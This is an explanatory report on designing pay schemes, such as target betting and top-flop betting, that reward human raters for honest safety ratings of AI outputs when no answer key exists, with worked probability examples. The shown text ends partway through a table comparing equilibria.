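# Paying human raters for honest safety ratings when the truth cannot be checked

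## Why honest safety ratings are hard to pay for

AI developers pay people to read what their models write and judge whether it could hurt somebody. This report calls these people raters, though they are also known as annotators, graders or validators. An item is one model output together with the prompt that produced it, and a rater who reports an item as harmful flags it. Honest ratings are hard to pay for because the developer usually has no answer key. Reports from a rater who read every word look much like reports from one who clicked through, and if both earn the same, raters have no financial reason to be careful. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, often in the context of product reviews and peer review. Some of the payment schemes they found make honest reporting the best-paid choice even when nobody ever learns the truth.

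### Where the ratings go

Many raters are contractors. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. They score the replies for faults such as flattery, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, and some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Other raters are specialists, such as the psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental distress for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

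Much of this material becomes training data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The developer merges the rankings where several people judged the same outputs. The developer then trains a separate reward model on the merged rankings to score any output, including outputs no person has read. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model towards outputs that score well. A false rating therefore also affects the scores of other outputs, because the reward model generalises from it. Labels of the same kind also train the filters that separate safe text from unsafe text in live products.

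Human testers' findings also guide safety work before a launch. Red teamers, people who attack a model on purpose to find its failures, tested OpenAI's voice models early in development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), their findings determined which risks the company worked on hardest, including sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Ratings also inform decisions to release models. OpenAI and its clinicians built tests that the company runs on new models before release, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers use benchmark results as criteria for deployment.

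### Why there is no answer key

Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it, so a rater who sees only the text lacks some of the information needed to judge its safety. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) took health and finance advice from three leading models and had it scored for safety twice, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, the score for the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. The judge was a language model, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight, but the direction is what one would expect.

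Using expert raters does not solve the problem either, because experts can disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 replies and agreed poorly, least of all on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each was applying a coherent clinical philosophy, and that these philosophies conflicted. Clinicians agreed well in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where they used a structured rubric with narrower questions. But this shows only that they answered the rubric's questions similarly, and those questions may or may not be the ones that determine whether a user comes to harm.

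Ratings are also hard to check because a reply's effects can appear long after the rater has finished. Jafari and colleagues point out that the effects of a mental-health reply unfold over months and years. Weidinger and colleagues compare AI systems with drugs, whose side effects often appear only once they are in use, so regulators depend on reports from doctors and patients. There is usually no such report for a single chatbot reply.

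Coyne adds that "right" may mean different things depending on the raters' role. If raters stand in for the designers, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said, and the designers can check a sample by labelling it themselves. If raters give evidence about a fact, the fact is the standard, whoever disagrees. If raters have authority as representatives of the public, their verdict sets the standard, and there is nothing further to check it against. The payment problem is worst in the last two cases, but even in the first, checking uses the designers' scarce time, which the raters were hired to save.

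### Three causes of false ratings

For the purpose of designing pay, a rating is false when it differs from what the rater concluded, or would have concluded after reading properly. The psychiatrists' conflicting judgements were not false in this sense. Pay can give people a reason to read and to report what they found, but no payment scheme can turn an honest mistake into a correct judgement.

The most obvious cause is that raters skip effort. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain that forming an opinion takes the rater time but benefits somebody else. They mention that staff at the news site Slashdot saw moderators rate comments faster than anyone could have read them. Working conditions in AI can also encourage raters to skip effort. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task,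 with no pay for tasks that ran over. International Business Times, citing interviews by the outlet 404 Media, reports that firms have dismissed contractors for letting an AI do the rating.

Even a rater who reads an item carefully and forms her own view may instead report the view she expects from her colleagues or her boss. Any reward for conformity, financial or not, encourages this. Coyne notes that in 2022 the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, counted it against prospective raters if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if the raters' job is to reproduce the researchers' preferences, but it is a poor way to learn something the researchers don't already believe.

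The remaining cause of dishonest ratings is a personal stake in the result. Miller and colleagues give the examples of a restaurant owner's friends, a bribed reviewer and a referee with a disciplinary agenda. Someone rating AI outputs might work for the company that wants to launch the product, or hold a grudge against it. One anonymous contractor told 404 Media that they either chose outputs at random, which avoids the effort of rating, or deliberately picked the worst one, which is close to sabotage. A single account doesn't show how common this is.

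Each cause needs a different remedy. To discourage skipped effort, the scheme must let raters who read the item expect to earn more than those who don't, by at least enough to make up for the effort of reading. To discourage guessing, pay must not favour the popular answer over the rater's own. When a rater has a personal stake, so that a certain report is worth some amount *c* to them, Miller and colleagues show that scaling up the payments can outweigh it, provided the designer knows roughly how large *c* is. This works for a mild preference, but it looks much less promising when the rater earns a few dollars an item and has an interest in a product launch. In that case, the older precautions that Miller and colleagues list (random selection, anonymity, recusal) probably help more.

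### Signals, priors and updating

One example can illustrate the definitions the theory needs. Suppose that 5% of the items in a pool are harmful, and that a careful rater flags a harmful item with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. These figures are invented, and the real share of harmful items varies enormously between pools. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking (this measures sensitive messages, not bad replies), while developers deliberately fill their test sets with hard cases.

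What the rater believes before reading is her prior. Here the prior is that an item has a 5% chance of being harmful. What she privately concludes from reading is her signal, which in this example is either "harmful" or "not harmful". Bayes' rule then gives the belief she should hold once she has the signal. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are harmful, and careful reading produces a "harmful" signal on 40 of them. The other 950 are harmless, and careful reading produces a mistaken "harmful" signal on 95. So 135 items look harmful, and 40 of those are:

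P(harmful | signal "harmful") = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 29.6%

The same thing happens in screening for a rare disease, where even a good test turns up many false alarms because so few people have the condition. OpenAI makes this comparison when discussing its own detection of rare conversations.

A flag is honest if the rater saw signs of harm, even if she still thinks the item is more likely harmless. The developer wants these signals because they can be combined. If two raters read the same item independently and both see harm, the probability that it is harmful rises to 77%, and with three it rises to 96%. If they had reported their best guesses instead, each would have said "probably fine" and the developer would have learned nothing.

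The rater can also forecast the report of a peer, meaning another careful and honest rater of the same item. After a "harmful" signal, she thinks the item has a 29.6% chance of being harmful and a 70.4% chance of being harmless. The peer flags a harmful item 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, so she expects a flag with probability 0.296 × 0.8 + 0.704 × 0.1, or 30.7%. After a "not harmful" signal, the same calculation gives 10.8%.

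A payment scheme is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, a rater can expect the best result by reporting honestly. Those assumptions often cover how the other raters behave, since a rater's pay may depend on what they do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each rater, in which no rater gains by changing only her own. Honesty is an equilibrium if honest reporting pays each rater best when the others are honest. There may be other equilibria, and some may pay raters more than honesty does.

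### If the truth came out later

Honest ratings would be easier to pay for if the truth came out later, as it does with weather forecasts. If everyone were going to learn next month whether the item was harmful, the developer could ask for the probability of harm and pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a person maximises her expected pay by stating the probability she actually believes. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses the Brier rule as its example. For a stated probability *q*, the score is 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − 2*q*² if it does not. Our rater believes the probability is 29.6%. If she says so, her expected score is 0.58. If she rounds down to zero because the item is "probably fine", it is 0.41, and if she hedges at one half, it is 0.50. Any departure from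 her real belief lowers her expected score by twice the square of the departure, so she has no reason to state a higher or lower number.

The rule needs an outcome to score against. Miller and colleagues list four problems that can arise with the outcome, and safety rating seems to have all of them. There may be no objective outcome, as when people disagree about what counts as harm. The outcome may be known only to the user who followed the advice. It may depend on the report itself. Their example is a committee member whose veto guarantees that the candidate is rejected. Similarly, if a rater's flag leads the developer to block a reply, nobody finds out what the reply would have done. Finally, the outcome may arrive too late to motivate anyone.

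### Why paying for agreement fails

With the truth out of reach, the obvious substitute is another rater. Give two people the same item and pay each of them a dollar if their reports match. This looks fair, and it feels like checking. Here is what the rater in the example expects to earn if her peer is careful and honest:

| Her signal | Chance that the peer flags | Expected pay for flagging | Expected pay for "safe" |
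|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30.7% | 30.7 cents | 69.3 cents |
| Not harmful | 10.8% | 10.8 cents | 89.2 cents |

A rater expects to earn more by reporting "safe", whatever she saw. When she has seen harm, reporting it costs her more than half of her expected pay, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. She also has no financial reason to read the items. If her peer is honest, she averages 81.3 cents an item by reporting honestly and 86.5 cents by answering "safe" without looking, which also takes less time. Once the peer works this out too, they reach an equilibrium in which both answer "safe" to everything and collect the full dollar per item. The developer would see perfect agreement between raters and no flagged items.

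Flat pay per item at least does not penalize raters for honestly flagging a problem. Raters earn the same whatever they report, so they have no financial reason to guess which answer pays best, but they also have none to read the item.

Matching pay can fail even when harm is common, though rarity makes the problem worse. With these error rates, it would support honesty if more than one item in seven were harmful, since a rater who saw harm would then expect her peer to see it too. But in an example from Miller and colleagues, good and bad products are equally common, and raters are so lenient that one who has a bad experience still gives the next rater a 54% chance of a good one. She therefore does best to report a good experience herself. The scheme fails because a rater can get a signal and still expect to be in the minority. She then expects to earn less for reporting it honestly, and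 in safety work the unexpected report is the one the developer most needs to hear.

In the example, the developer could solve the problem by paying more for a matching flag than for a matching "safe". If a matching "safe" still pays $1, a matching flag has to pay more than $2.25 to make flagging worthwhile for a rater who saw harm, and less than $8.25 to keep a rater who saw nothing wrong from flagging in the hope of a larger payment, so $4 would work. But these limits depend on how common harm is. If 1% of the items are harmful instead of 5%, the lower limit rises to about $5.56, and at $4 a rater who saw harm again expects to earn more by answering "safe". To set the payment, the developer has to know how common harm is and how often raters err, which is much of what it hired them to find out.

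In the table, the rater expects a peer to flag any given item with probability 13.5% before she reads it. A "harmful" signal raises this to 30.7%, and a "not harmful" signal lowers it to 10.8%. Kong and colleagues assume in their model that a signal always raises the rater's expectation that others have received the same one, even if she still believes that most have not. A scheme can therefore base payment on the change in her expectation, which reveals what she saw, rather than on its level, which favours "safe" after either signal. Target betting does this by having the rater choose between a bet on the item she has just read and a bet on a random other item, for which her expectation is still 13.5%.

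## How target betting works

In target betting, a rater bets on either the item she read or a random one. Both bets carry the same prize, and each wins if its item scores above a cutoff. In *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, Baillon and Xu (2021) proved that, on fairly mild assumptions, a rater who saw harm is more likely to win by betting on the item she read, and a rater who saw none by betting on the random one. The developer can therefore infer from her choice what she saw.

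Target betting is the earlier name for the scheme that the published paper calls threshold betting. Xu and Baillon (2019) used the earlier name in slides with the same title as the paper. In their example, somebody who has just watched a new Avengers film can bet either that it will score above 0.8 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes or that a random other superhero film will. An undated poster by Baillon and Xu, also titled *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, offers the same choice, with the same 0.8 threshold, under the name "threshold betting". The new name was in use by 2020, when it appeared in Xu's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting Preferences and Private Information*. According to the thesis, the idea came from an earlier experiment with a different scheme, in which participants who suspected others of lying began to ignore their own signals. Xu wanted a scheme that depended less on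 such beliefs.

### The bet, step by step

The simplest case has a score that the rater cannot influence. Suppose the developer has a separate panel of five honest raters, and an item's score is the number of panel members who flag it. (If the bettors' own choices made up the scores, each rater's pay would depend on what the others did, and the analysis would need some game theory.) The bet then goes as follows:

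1. The developer describes the pool of items to the rater and gives her one item from it at random.
2. She reads the item and privately concludes that it is harmful or not harmful.
3. She bets either on this item or on another one, which the developer will pick at random from the rest of the pool. A bet on her own item counts as a flag.
4. The panel reviews whichever item she bet on. If the score exceeds the cutoff, she wins a fixed prize, say $1. Otherwise she gets nothing.

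With a cutoff of two flags, a bet wins if at least three of the five panel members flag the item.

The developer can settle a random sample of the bets and convene the panel only for those. If the panel reviewed every item, the developer would hardly need a sixth rater. When the developer settles one bet in ten, both bets become ten times less likely to win, so the rater's better choice stays the same. The prize has to be ten times larger to give the rater the same incentive to read the item. The score need not come from a panel. Baillon and Xu suggest using box-office takings for films, or the price in a prediction market.

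The rater must also believe that the developer cannot rig the result. A developer that controlled the scores could save money by making raters lose their bets, and Baillon and Xu point out that a suspicious rater would treat the bet as a game against the developer. They recommend using scores controlled by an independent third party or produced by many people. Nobody should know the score when the rater bets, which is a problem for things like hotels that already have public ratings.

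### What the rater has to believe

Let *t* = 1 mean a "harmful" signal and *t* = 0 a "not harmful" one. Let *Y* be the score of the item the rater reads, *Z* the score of the other, randomly chosen item, and *y* the cutoff. Every probability below is the rater's belief, which may be wrong.

The first assumption is an identical prior across items. Before reading, she thinks her item and the other one are equally likely to exceed any given cutoff:

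P(Y > y) = P(Z > y)

The items must therefore be similar in kind. Baillon and Xu warn against putting blockbusters and independent films in one collection, because people expect different scores for them. The assumption is easier to defend when raters know little about the pool and the developer assigns items at random.

The second assumption is signal assortment, which the published paper calls comparative informativeness:

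P(t = 1 | Y > y) > P(t = 1 | Z > y)

The assumption compares two pieces of news the rater might hear before reading. In the running example, she has a 13.5% chance of seeing harm in whatever item she gets. If she heard that the panel had given her item more than two flags, that chance would rise to 69.7%. If she heard the same about another item, it would stay at 13.5%. The assumption requires only that news about her own item raise the chance more than the same news about another item. News about the other item may also raise it a little, or even lower it, as when a great third film in a series makes somebody expect less of the fourth. In the 2019 slides, the assumption fails for a bet on whether a film's director is taller than 175 cm. Liking the film is unrelated to the director's height, so the rater has no reason to prefer either bet.

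The third assumption is that, given two bets with the same prize, the rater takes the one she thinks is more likely to win.

Before reading, she should therefore be indifferent between the two bets. Baillon and Xu suggest using this to test the first and third assumptions together. A developer could offer the bets before anybody has read anything. If raters kept choosing one bet even when the other paid slightly more, they would either expect different scores from the two items or be choosing on some basis other than the chance of winning.

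### From Bayes' rule to honest betting

The result for target betting is Theorem 2 in Baillon and Xu's paper, and the proof is short. Suppose the rater has seen harm. Bayes' rule gives her chance of winning with each bet:

P(Y > y | t = 1) = P(t = 1 | Y > y) × P(Y > y) / P(t = 1)

P(Z > y | t = 1) = P(t = 1 | Z > y) × P(Z > y) / P(t = 1)

Both lines have the same divisor, and P(Y > y) equals P(Z > y) because she has the same prior for every item. The lines therefore differ only in the first factor on the right. Signal assortment makes that factor larger for her own item, so she should bet on the item she read.

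Now suppose she has seen nothing wrong. Her chance of winning before reading is an average over the two signals she might get:

P(Y > y) = P(t = 1) × P(Y > y | t = 1) + P(t = 0) × P(Y > y | t = 0)

The same equation holds with *Z* in place of *Y*, and the two equations have equal totals on the left. Her own item has the larger chance after a "harmful" signal, so it must have the smaller chance after a "not harmful" one, and in that case she should bet on the random item.

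The argument works only if the rater is unsure whether the score will exceed the cutoff. Five people can give an item at most five flags, so with a cutoff of five, neither bet could win and the rater would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

Before she reads, her prior affects both bets' chances of winning equally, so the scheme doesn't need raters to share a prior. One rater may think that 5% of the pool is harmful and another that 20% is, but each will bet on her own item after seeing harm. The developer doesn't need to know either rater's prior, which is an advantage over paying extra for matching flags.

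### What the bets are worth

Suppose the panel members are as accurate as the rater, so each flags a harmful item with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. At least three of the five will then flag a harmful item 94.2% of the time and a harmless one 0.86% of the time. After a "harmful" signal, the rater thinks her item has a 29.6% chance of being harmful, so a bet on it wins with probability

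0.296 × 0.942 + 0.704 × 0.0086 ≈ 28.5%

A random item has only a 5% chance of being harmful, so a bet on it wins with probability 0.05 × 0.942 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.5%. The same calculation gives the other chances of winning:

| Share of pool that is harmful | Rater's signal | Bet on the item read | Bet on a random item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Harmful | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| 5% | Not harmful | 1.9% | 5.5% |
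| 20% | Harmful | 63.1% | 19.5% |
| 20% | Not harmful | 5.8% | 19.5% |

When only 5% of the pool is harmful, a rater who flags after seeing harm still loses her bet 71% of the time. She should flag anyway, because answering "safe" would lose more than 94% of the time. Under matching pay, she would do better to answer "safe".

Under target betting, a rater also earns less if she answers without reading. If she always bets on her own item, or always on the random one, she wins 5.5% of the time. If she reads and bets honestly, she sees harm in 13.5% of items and wins 0.135 × 28.5% + 0.865 × 5.5%, or 8.6% of the time. If she reads and lies about everything, she wins 2.4% of the time. With a $1 prize, careful reading is worth about 3 cents an item. In the pool where 20% of items are harmful, careful reading raises her chance of winning from 19.5% to 30.0%, worth about 10 cents an item.

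Baillon and Xu prove that reading always has some positive value under their assumptions, so a rater will bear some cost to do it. How much value depends on the pool, the rater and the panel. In this example, it is the product of four numbers:

share harmful × share harmless × (rater's hit rate − rater's false-alarm rate) × (chance that a harmful item beats the cutoff − chance that a harmless one does)

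For the 5% pool, that is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.934, or 0.031. Careful reading pays more than skimming because it raises the third factor. If a rater skims, catching half the harmful items and wrongly flagging a fifth of the harmless ones, that factor is 0.3 instead of 0.7, and her reading is worth only 1.3 cents instead of 3.1.

Three cents is not much for reading a long chatbot conversation, so the prize would have to be bigger. Suppose reading takes two minutes and the rater values her time at $15 an hour, so each item takes 50 cents' worth of her time. If she cares only about average pay, the prize must be at least $16 in the 5% pool. An honest rater would then earn about $1.39 an item on average, though she could have averaged 89 cents without reading. In the 20% pool, a prize of about $4.80 is enough, and she would earn about $1.43. When harm is rarer, the developer therefore pays about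 the same per item, but the rater's pay is more erratic because she wins a large prize about once in twelve items instead of a smaller one about once in three.

Baillon and Xu warn that very large prizes can tempt people to look for information other than their own signal. For example, a rater might ask colleagues what the panel tends to flag, even though the developer wants her own opinion of the item.

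### Risk, biased scores and random cutoffs

A payment that varies with the stated answer can lead a cautious rater to misreport. Under the Brier rule, a rater who honestly states a 29.6% probability of harm scores about 0.82 if the item is harmless, but only 0.01 if it is harmful. Stating 50% guarantees her a score of 0.50, and a rater who dislikes risk enough would choose that despite the lower average score.

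In target betting, the rater cannot hedge like this. Both bets pay either the prize or nothing, so they differ only in how likely the prize is, and anyone who wants the prize should choose the likelier bet. This holds even for people who misjudge probabilities, for example by treating a 5% chance as 10%, as long as a larger chance always seems larger to them. The rater's attitude to risk still affects whether she reads at all, because the effort of reading is certain but only slightly improves her chance of a prize.

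Honest betting can also remain best when the score is biased. Suppose the panel is far too lenient, and each member flags a harmful item only 40% of the time and a harmless one 2% of the time. Only about a third of harmful items would then get more than two flags. But a rater in the 5% pool who saw harm would still have a 9.4% chance of winning on her own item, against 1.6% on a random one. If she saw none, her own item would have a 0.4% chance. She would still do best to bet honestly, though the value of reading falls from 3.1 cents to 1.1. Baillon and Xu give the example of a film series whose fans see every instalment, good or bad. Its takings are a poor measure of quality, but they can still support honest bets as long as good films tend to earn more. If the panel flagged harmless items more often than harmful ones, the rater would do best to bet against her own judgment. Problems also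 arise if she can tell from the item how the panel will err.

The developer doesn't have to choose the cutoff in advance. Signal assortment applies at every cutoff, so after seeing harm the rater thinks her item is more likely than a random one to get more than zero flags, more than one, and so on. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Baillon and Xu therefore let the developer draw the cutoff at random after the rater has bet. This helps when the developer doesn't know which scores the rater thinks are possible, since a cutoff she considers impossible to exceed would give her no reason to bet honestly.

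In the 5% pool, reading is worth 2.0 cents with a cutoff of zero, 3.1 cents with a cutoff of two and 1.1 cents with a cutoff of four. If the developer draws a cutoff from zero to four with equal probability, reading is worth 2.3 cents on average. An item with three flags beats three of those five cutoffs, so a bet on it wins with probability 3/5. The developer would get the same result by picking one panel member at random and paying out if that person flagged the item. The chances of winning are then the peer forecasts from the previous section: 30.7% for the rater's own item after she sees harm, 10.8% after she sees none, and 13.5% for a random item either way. One honest reviewer per settled bet is therefore enough, although the incentive to read is somewhat weaker than with a fixed cutoff of two.

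### Top-flop betting

Baillon and Xu also propose top-flop betting, which compares the two scores directly and needs no cutoff. The rater bets either that her item will score higher than a random other item (a top bet) or that it will score lower (a flop bet). Either bet loses if the scores tie. By their Theorem 1, she should bet top after seeing harm and flop after seeing none.

In the 5% pool with the original panel, a top bet wins 46.4% of the time after a "harmful" signal, and a flop bet wins 22.0% of the time. After a "not harmful" signal, a top bet wins 26.4% of the time and a flop bet 30.2%. A rater who doesn't read wins 29.1% of the time with either bet, while one who reads and bets honestly wins 32.4%, so reading earns an average of 3.3 cents more per bet. That gain is slightly larger than in target betting, but the panel has to review both items to settle each bet.

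Theorem 1 also needs an extra assumption. The two scores must be independent, both before the rater has her signal and once she has it. The proof goes through each score *s* that the other item might get and adds up the chances that her own item beats it:

P(Y > Z | t = 1) = sum over *s* of P(Z = s | t = 1) × P(Y > s | t = 1)

After a "harmful" signal, *Y* tends to be higher than *Z*, so swapping the two items would make this sum smaller. The swapped sum is the chance that the flop bet wins, so top is the better bet. But multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the scores are independent given the signal.

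The result can fail if the two items' scores are not independent. Suppose that, after seeing harm, the rater thinks three outcomes are equally likely. Her item and the other get one and two flags respectively, or two and three, or five and one. Her item is at least as likely as the other to exceed any cutoff, and more likely to exceed three or four. Yet the flop bet wins two times out of three. Scores might depend on each other in a similar way if the panel had a quota of flags to hand out, because a flag for one item would leave fewer for the rest.

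Target betting avoids this problem because each bet depends on one item's score. Suppose the rater thinks it equally likely that 5% or 20% of the pool is harmful. The scores are then dependent, because flags on one item suggest that more of the pool is harmful. If she sees harm in her own item, the random item's chance of beating the cutoff rises from 12.5% to 14.5%, but her own item's chance rises to 50.6%, so she still does best to bet on her own. Top-flop betting would also work here, because the scores are independent once the share of harmful items is fixed, but Theorem 1 as stated doesn't cover this case.

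### Why the bet needs a second item

A simpler scheme would let the rater bet for or against the item she has read, with the same prize for predicting correctly whether it will get more than two flags. In the 5% pool, a rater who saw harm gives her item a 28.5% chance of getting more than two flags, so she would bet against it. She would also bet against it if she saw nothing wrong, so the developer would learn nothing from her bet. A rater who saw the same harm but believed that 20% of the pool was harmful would give the item a 63.1% chance and bet for it. With this panel and cutoff, the bet reveals what the rater saw only if she believes that between 12% and 83% of items are harmful.

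A bet on a single item can work if its price is set correctly. In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) have people bet on whether the share of "yes" answers to a question will be higher or lower than everybody expected beforehand. People who answer "yes" receive the actual share minus the expected share, and people who answer "no" receive the expected share minus the actual share. In the running example, the expected share of flags is 13.5%. A rater expects more than that after seeing harm and less after seeing none, so she would bet honestly. This method doesn't need a pool of similar items.

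However, it requires everyone to share the same prior expectation, which Baillon and colleagues call a strong assumption. A rater who thought 20% of the pool was harmful would expect a flag rate of 13.7% even after seeing nothing wrong. That is just above the price of 13.5%, so she would bet on "higher" whatever she saw. The payments also vary in size, and Baillon and colleagues have to assume that people are risk-neutral. Target betting replaces the price with a random item, which each rater values by her own prior.

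## When the score comes from the other bettors

A separate panel requires the developer to use experts' time. Baillon and Xu also analyse a game without one, in which an item's score is the number of other raters who bet on it after reading it. A rater's pay then depends on what her colleagues do. Honest betting is still an equilibrium, but in some other equilibria raters earn several times as much without reading anything.

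### Four raters and two items

The smallest version of the game has four raters. Raters 1 and 2 read item A, and raters 3 and 4 read item B. Rater 1 wins a bet on A if rater 2 has also bet on A, and she wins a bet on B if rater 3 has bet on B. Rater 4's choice doesn't affect her result, because the rules leave out one of B's raters so that both scores count the same number of people. Each score is therefore zero or one, and the cutoff has to be zero. The table shows rater 1's result in this game and in the top-flop version, where a top bet counts as a flag.

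| Rater 2 flags A | Rater 3 flags B | Target: bet on A | Target: bet on B | Top bet | Flop bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Loses | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| No | Yes | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| Yes | No | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Yes | Yes | Wins | Wins | Loses | Loses |

Suppose the raters are as accurate as in the running example and the other three are honest. If rater 1 sees harm in A, she thinks there is a 30.7% chance that rater 2 saw it too and a 13.5% chance that rater 3 saw harm in B, so she should bet on A. If she sees no harm in A, the chance that rater 2 saw harm there falls to 10.8%, and B becomes the better bet. She wins 15.8% of the time if she reads and bets honestly, compared with 13.5% if she bets without reading.

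Larger games work the same way, with at least two raters per item. In the formal version, each rater's alternative is the next item on a list, and the alternative for raters of the last item is the first item.

### What the theorems establish

Under Baillon and Xu's Theorem 4, honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium in target betting if every rater has the same prior across items, believes in signal assortment and takes the likelier bet. Strict means that a rater who departs from honesty after either signal lowers her chance of winning. As in the single-rater case, every rater must be unsure whether the scores will exceed the cutoff, and a random cutoff helps. Theorem 3 gives the same result for top-flop betting if we also assume that the two items' scores are independent.

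The proofs rely on the result for a single rater. If everyone else bets honestly, the number of people who bet on an item equals the number who saw harm in it. The score then behaves like one from an honest panel, so the rater's best reply is to bet honestly too.

Both theorems also assume common knowledge, meaning that every rater knows what the others believe, knows that they know what she believes, and so on. No workforce of thousands of contractors could literally meet this condition. Baillon and Xu argue that raters mainly need to know that their colleagues share one belief, that two people's signals are more closely related when both have read the same item. Raters may still disagree about how common harm is, and may even think that some colleagues dislike everything.

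However, a rater must also expect her colleagues to bet honestly, and the theorems give her no reason to. Some dishonesty does little damage. Suppose rater 1 thinks that half of her colleagues never flag anything. After seeing harm, she gives A a 15.4% chance of winning and B a 6.75% chance, so she should still be honest, although reading is worth only half as much to her.

Coordinated dishonesty is more dangerous. Suppose 15% of items contain an alarming keyword unrelated to harm, and some colleagues flag every item that contains it. If rater 1 thinks each colleague has more than about a 3% chance of doing this, she should flag a keyword item even if she finds nothing wrong with it.

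### Equilibria that pay better than honesty

Suppose six people read each item and each rater bets on scores made up of the other five people's choices, with the cutoff still at two. If everyone is honest, each rater wins 8.6% of the time, as with the panel. If everyone always bets on her own item, every score is five and everyone always wins. Nobody can then gain by betting differently, even though the bets contain no information.

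A developer would soon notice that raters had flagged every item. A shared cue is harder to detect. Suppose everyone flags the items that contain the keyword and bets on the random item otherwise. A rater whose item has the keyword is certain to win. If it doesn't, she wins when the random item has it:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 27.75%

That is more than three times what honest raters earn, although the keyword is unrelated to harm. The raters flag 15% of items, close to the 13.5% that honest raters would flag, so the total looks normal. If one rater read the text while the rest followed the keyword, she would win only 15% of the time, because nothing she found in it would help her predict their bets.

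The same problem arises outside betting. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study students who grade each other's essays and can see the length and formatting at a glance. They prove that, for any scheme that pays on reports alone without knowing how the raters' signals are distributed, there are settings in which every rater would be better off if all of them reported a cue that takes no effort to see. The proof uses a cue that follows the same pattern across raters as their careful judgements do, so the scheme has to pay the same for both. A given pool may not contain such a cue, but in the example, reporting a keyword found in just 4.4% of items would already pay as well as reporting honestly.

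Raters would still have to settle on the same cue. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) examines how people might reason their way to an equilibrium when a scheme pays them for matching each other's answers. When the question asks for an average, natural inference leads them to an equilibrium based on common knowledge, though with other questions it may not. Unlike a private judgement, a keyword that everyone can see is a good candidate for common knowledge. A later section covers experiments on whether paid people find these equilibria.

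### When the cue is a chatbot

Raters who all paste their items into the same chatbot get much the same verdicts without coordinating beforehand. Suppose the chatbot is exactly as accurate as a rater and gives everyone the same answer. It flags 13.5% of items, and if everyone follows it, each rater wins 25.2% of the time. The developer sees six people agree about every flagged item, which would make harm almost certain if their "harmful" signals were independent. Because all six copied the same signal, the item has only a 29.6% chance of being harmful. With a perfect chatbot, which would flag only the 5% of items that are harmful, raters would win just 9.75% of the time because they would have fewer flagged items to bet on.

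The chatbot is a problem even if nobody else uses it. Suppose its mistakes are unrelated to the other raters' mistakes. A rater who follows it while her colleagues read honestly wins 8.6% of the time, the same as if she had read. If she minds the effort at all, she is better off not reading. An outside panel wouldn't prevent this, since the chatbot's verdict would predict the panel's score just as well as her own signal does.

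Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer runs a chatbot over the items and compares raters only on items that got the same verdict from it. A rater gains a point if her answer matches another rater's answer about the same item, and loses one if it matches that rater's answer about a different item. A rater who copies the chatbot matches equally often in both cases, so her score is near zero. Careful raters match more often on the same item because they notice things that the chatbot's verdict leaves out.

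To test this, Zhang and colleagues took existing human labels and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, including up to a fifth who copied GPT-4. On a set of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, the method ranked an original rater above a cheat about 85% of the time, against 70% without the chatbot adjustment. On toxicity labels for 3,459 social media comments, the adjustment raised this only from 89% to 91%. These figures measure how well the method detects cheats after the fact, and nobody in the test was responding to payments.

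The method works best when the developer's chatbot is the one the raters use. If the developer doesn't know which one that is, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several and taking each rater's lowest score. They also show that raters can sometimes score higher than they would by being honest if they read an item and then blend their own view with the chatbot's. The test used GPT-4 and four smaller or older models, so the results may not hold for current chatbots. If a model judges better than people do, the remaining agreement between human raters may just reflect shared errors.

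Target betting could use the idea by drawing the random item from those the chatbot gave the same verdict as the item the rater read. In the example, with honest colleagues and an equally accurate chatbot, a rater who copied the chatbot would win 5.5% of the time and one who read the item would win 8.0%. Copying would be worth nothing, and reading would be worth somewhat less than before.

### Repairs within the game

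Baillon and Xu suggest paying nothing when both items get the maximum score, which removes the reward for flagging everything. Top-flop betting has the same effect, because a tie counts as a loss. The next table shows how often each rater wins under the three rules when everyone follows the same strategy, again with six raters per item.

| What everyone does | Target betting | Target betting, no pay at double maximum | Top-flop betting |
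|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and bets honestly | 8.6% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| Always bets on own item | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows a keyword in 15% of items | 27.8% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
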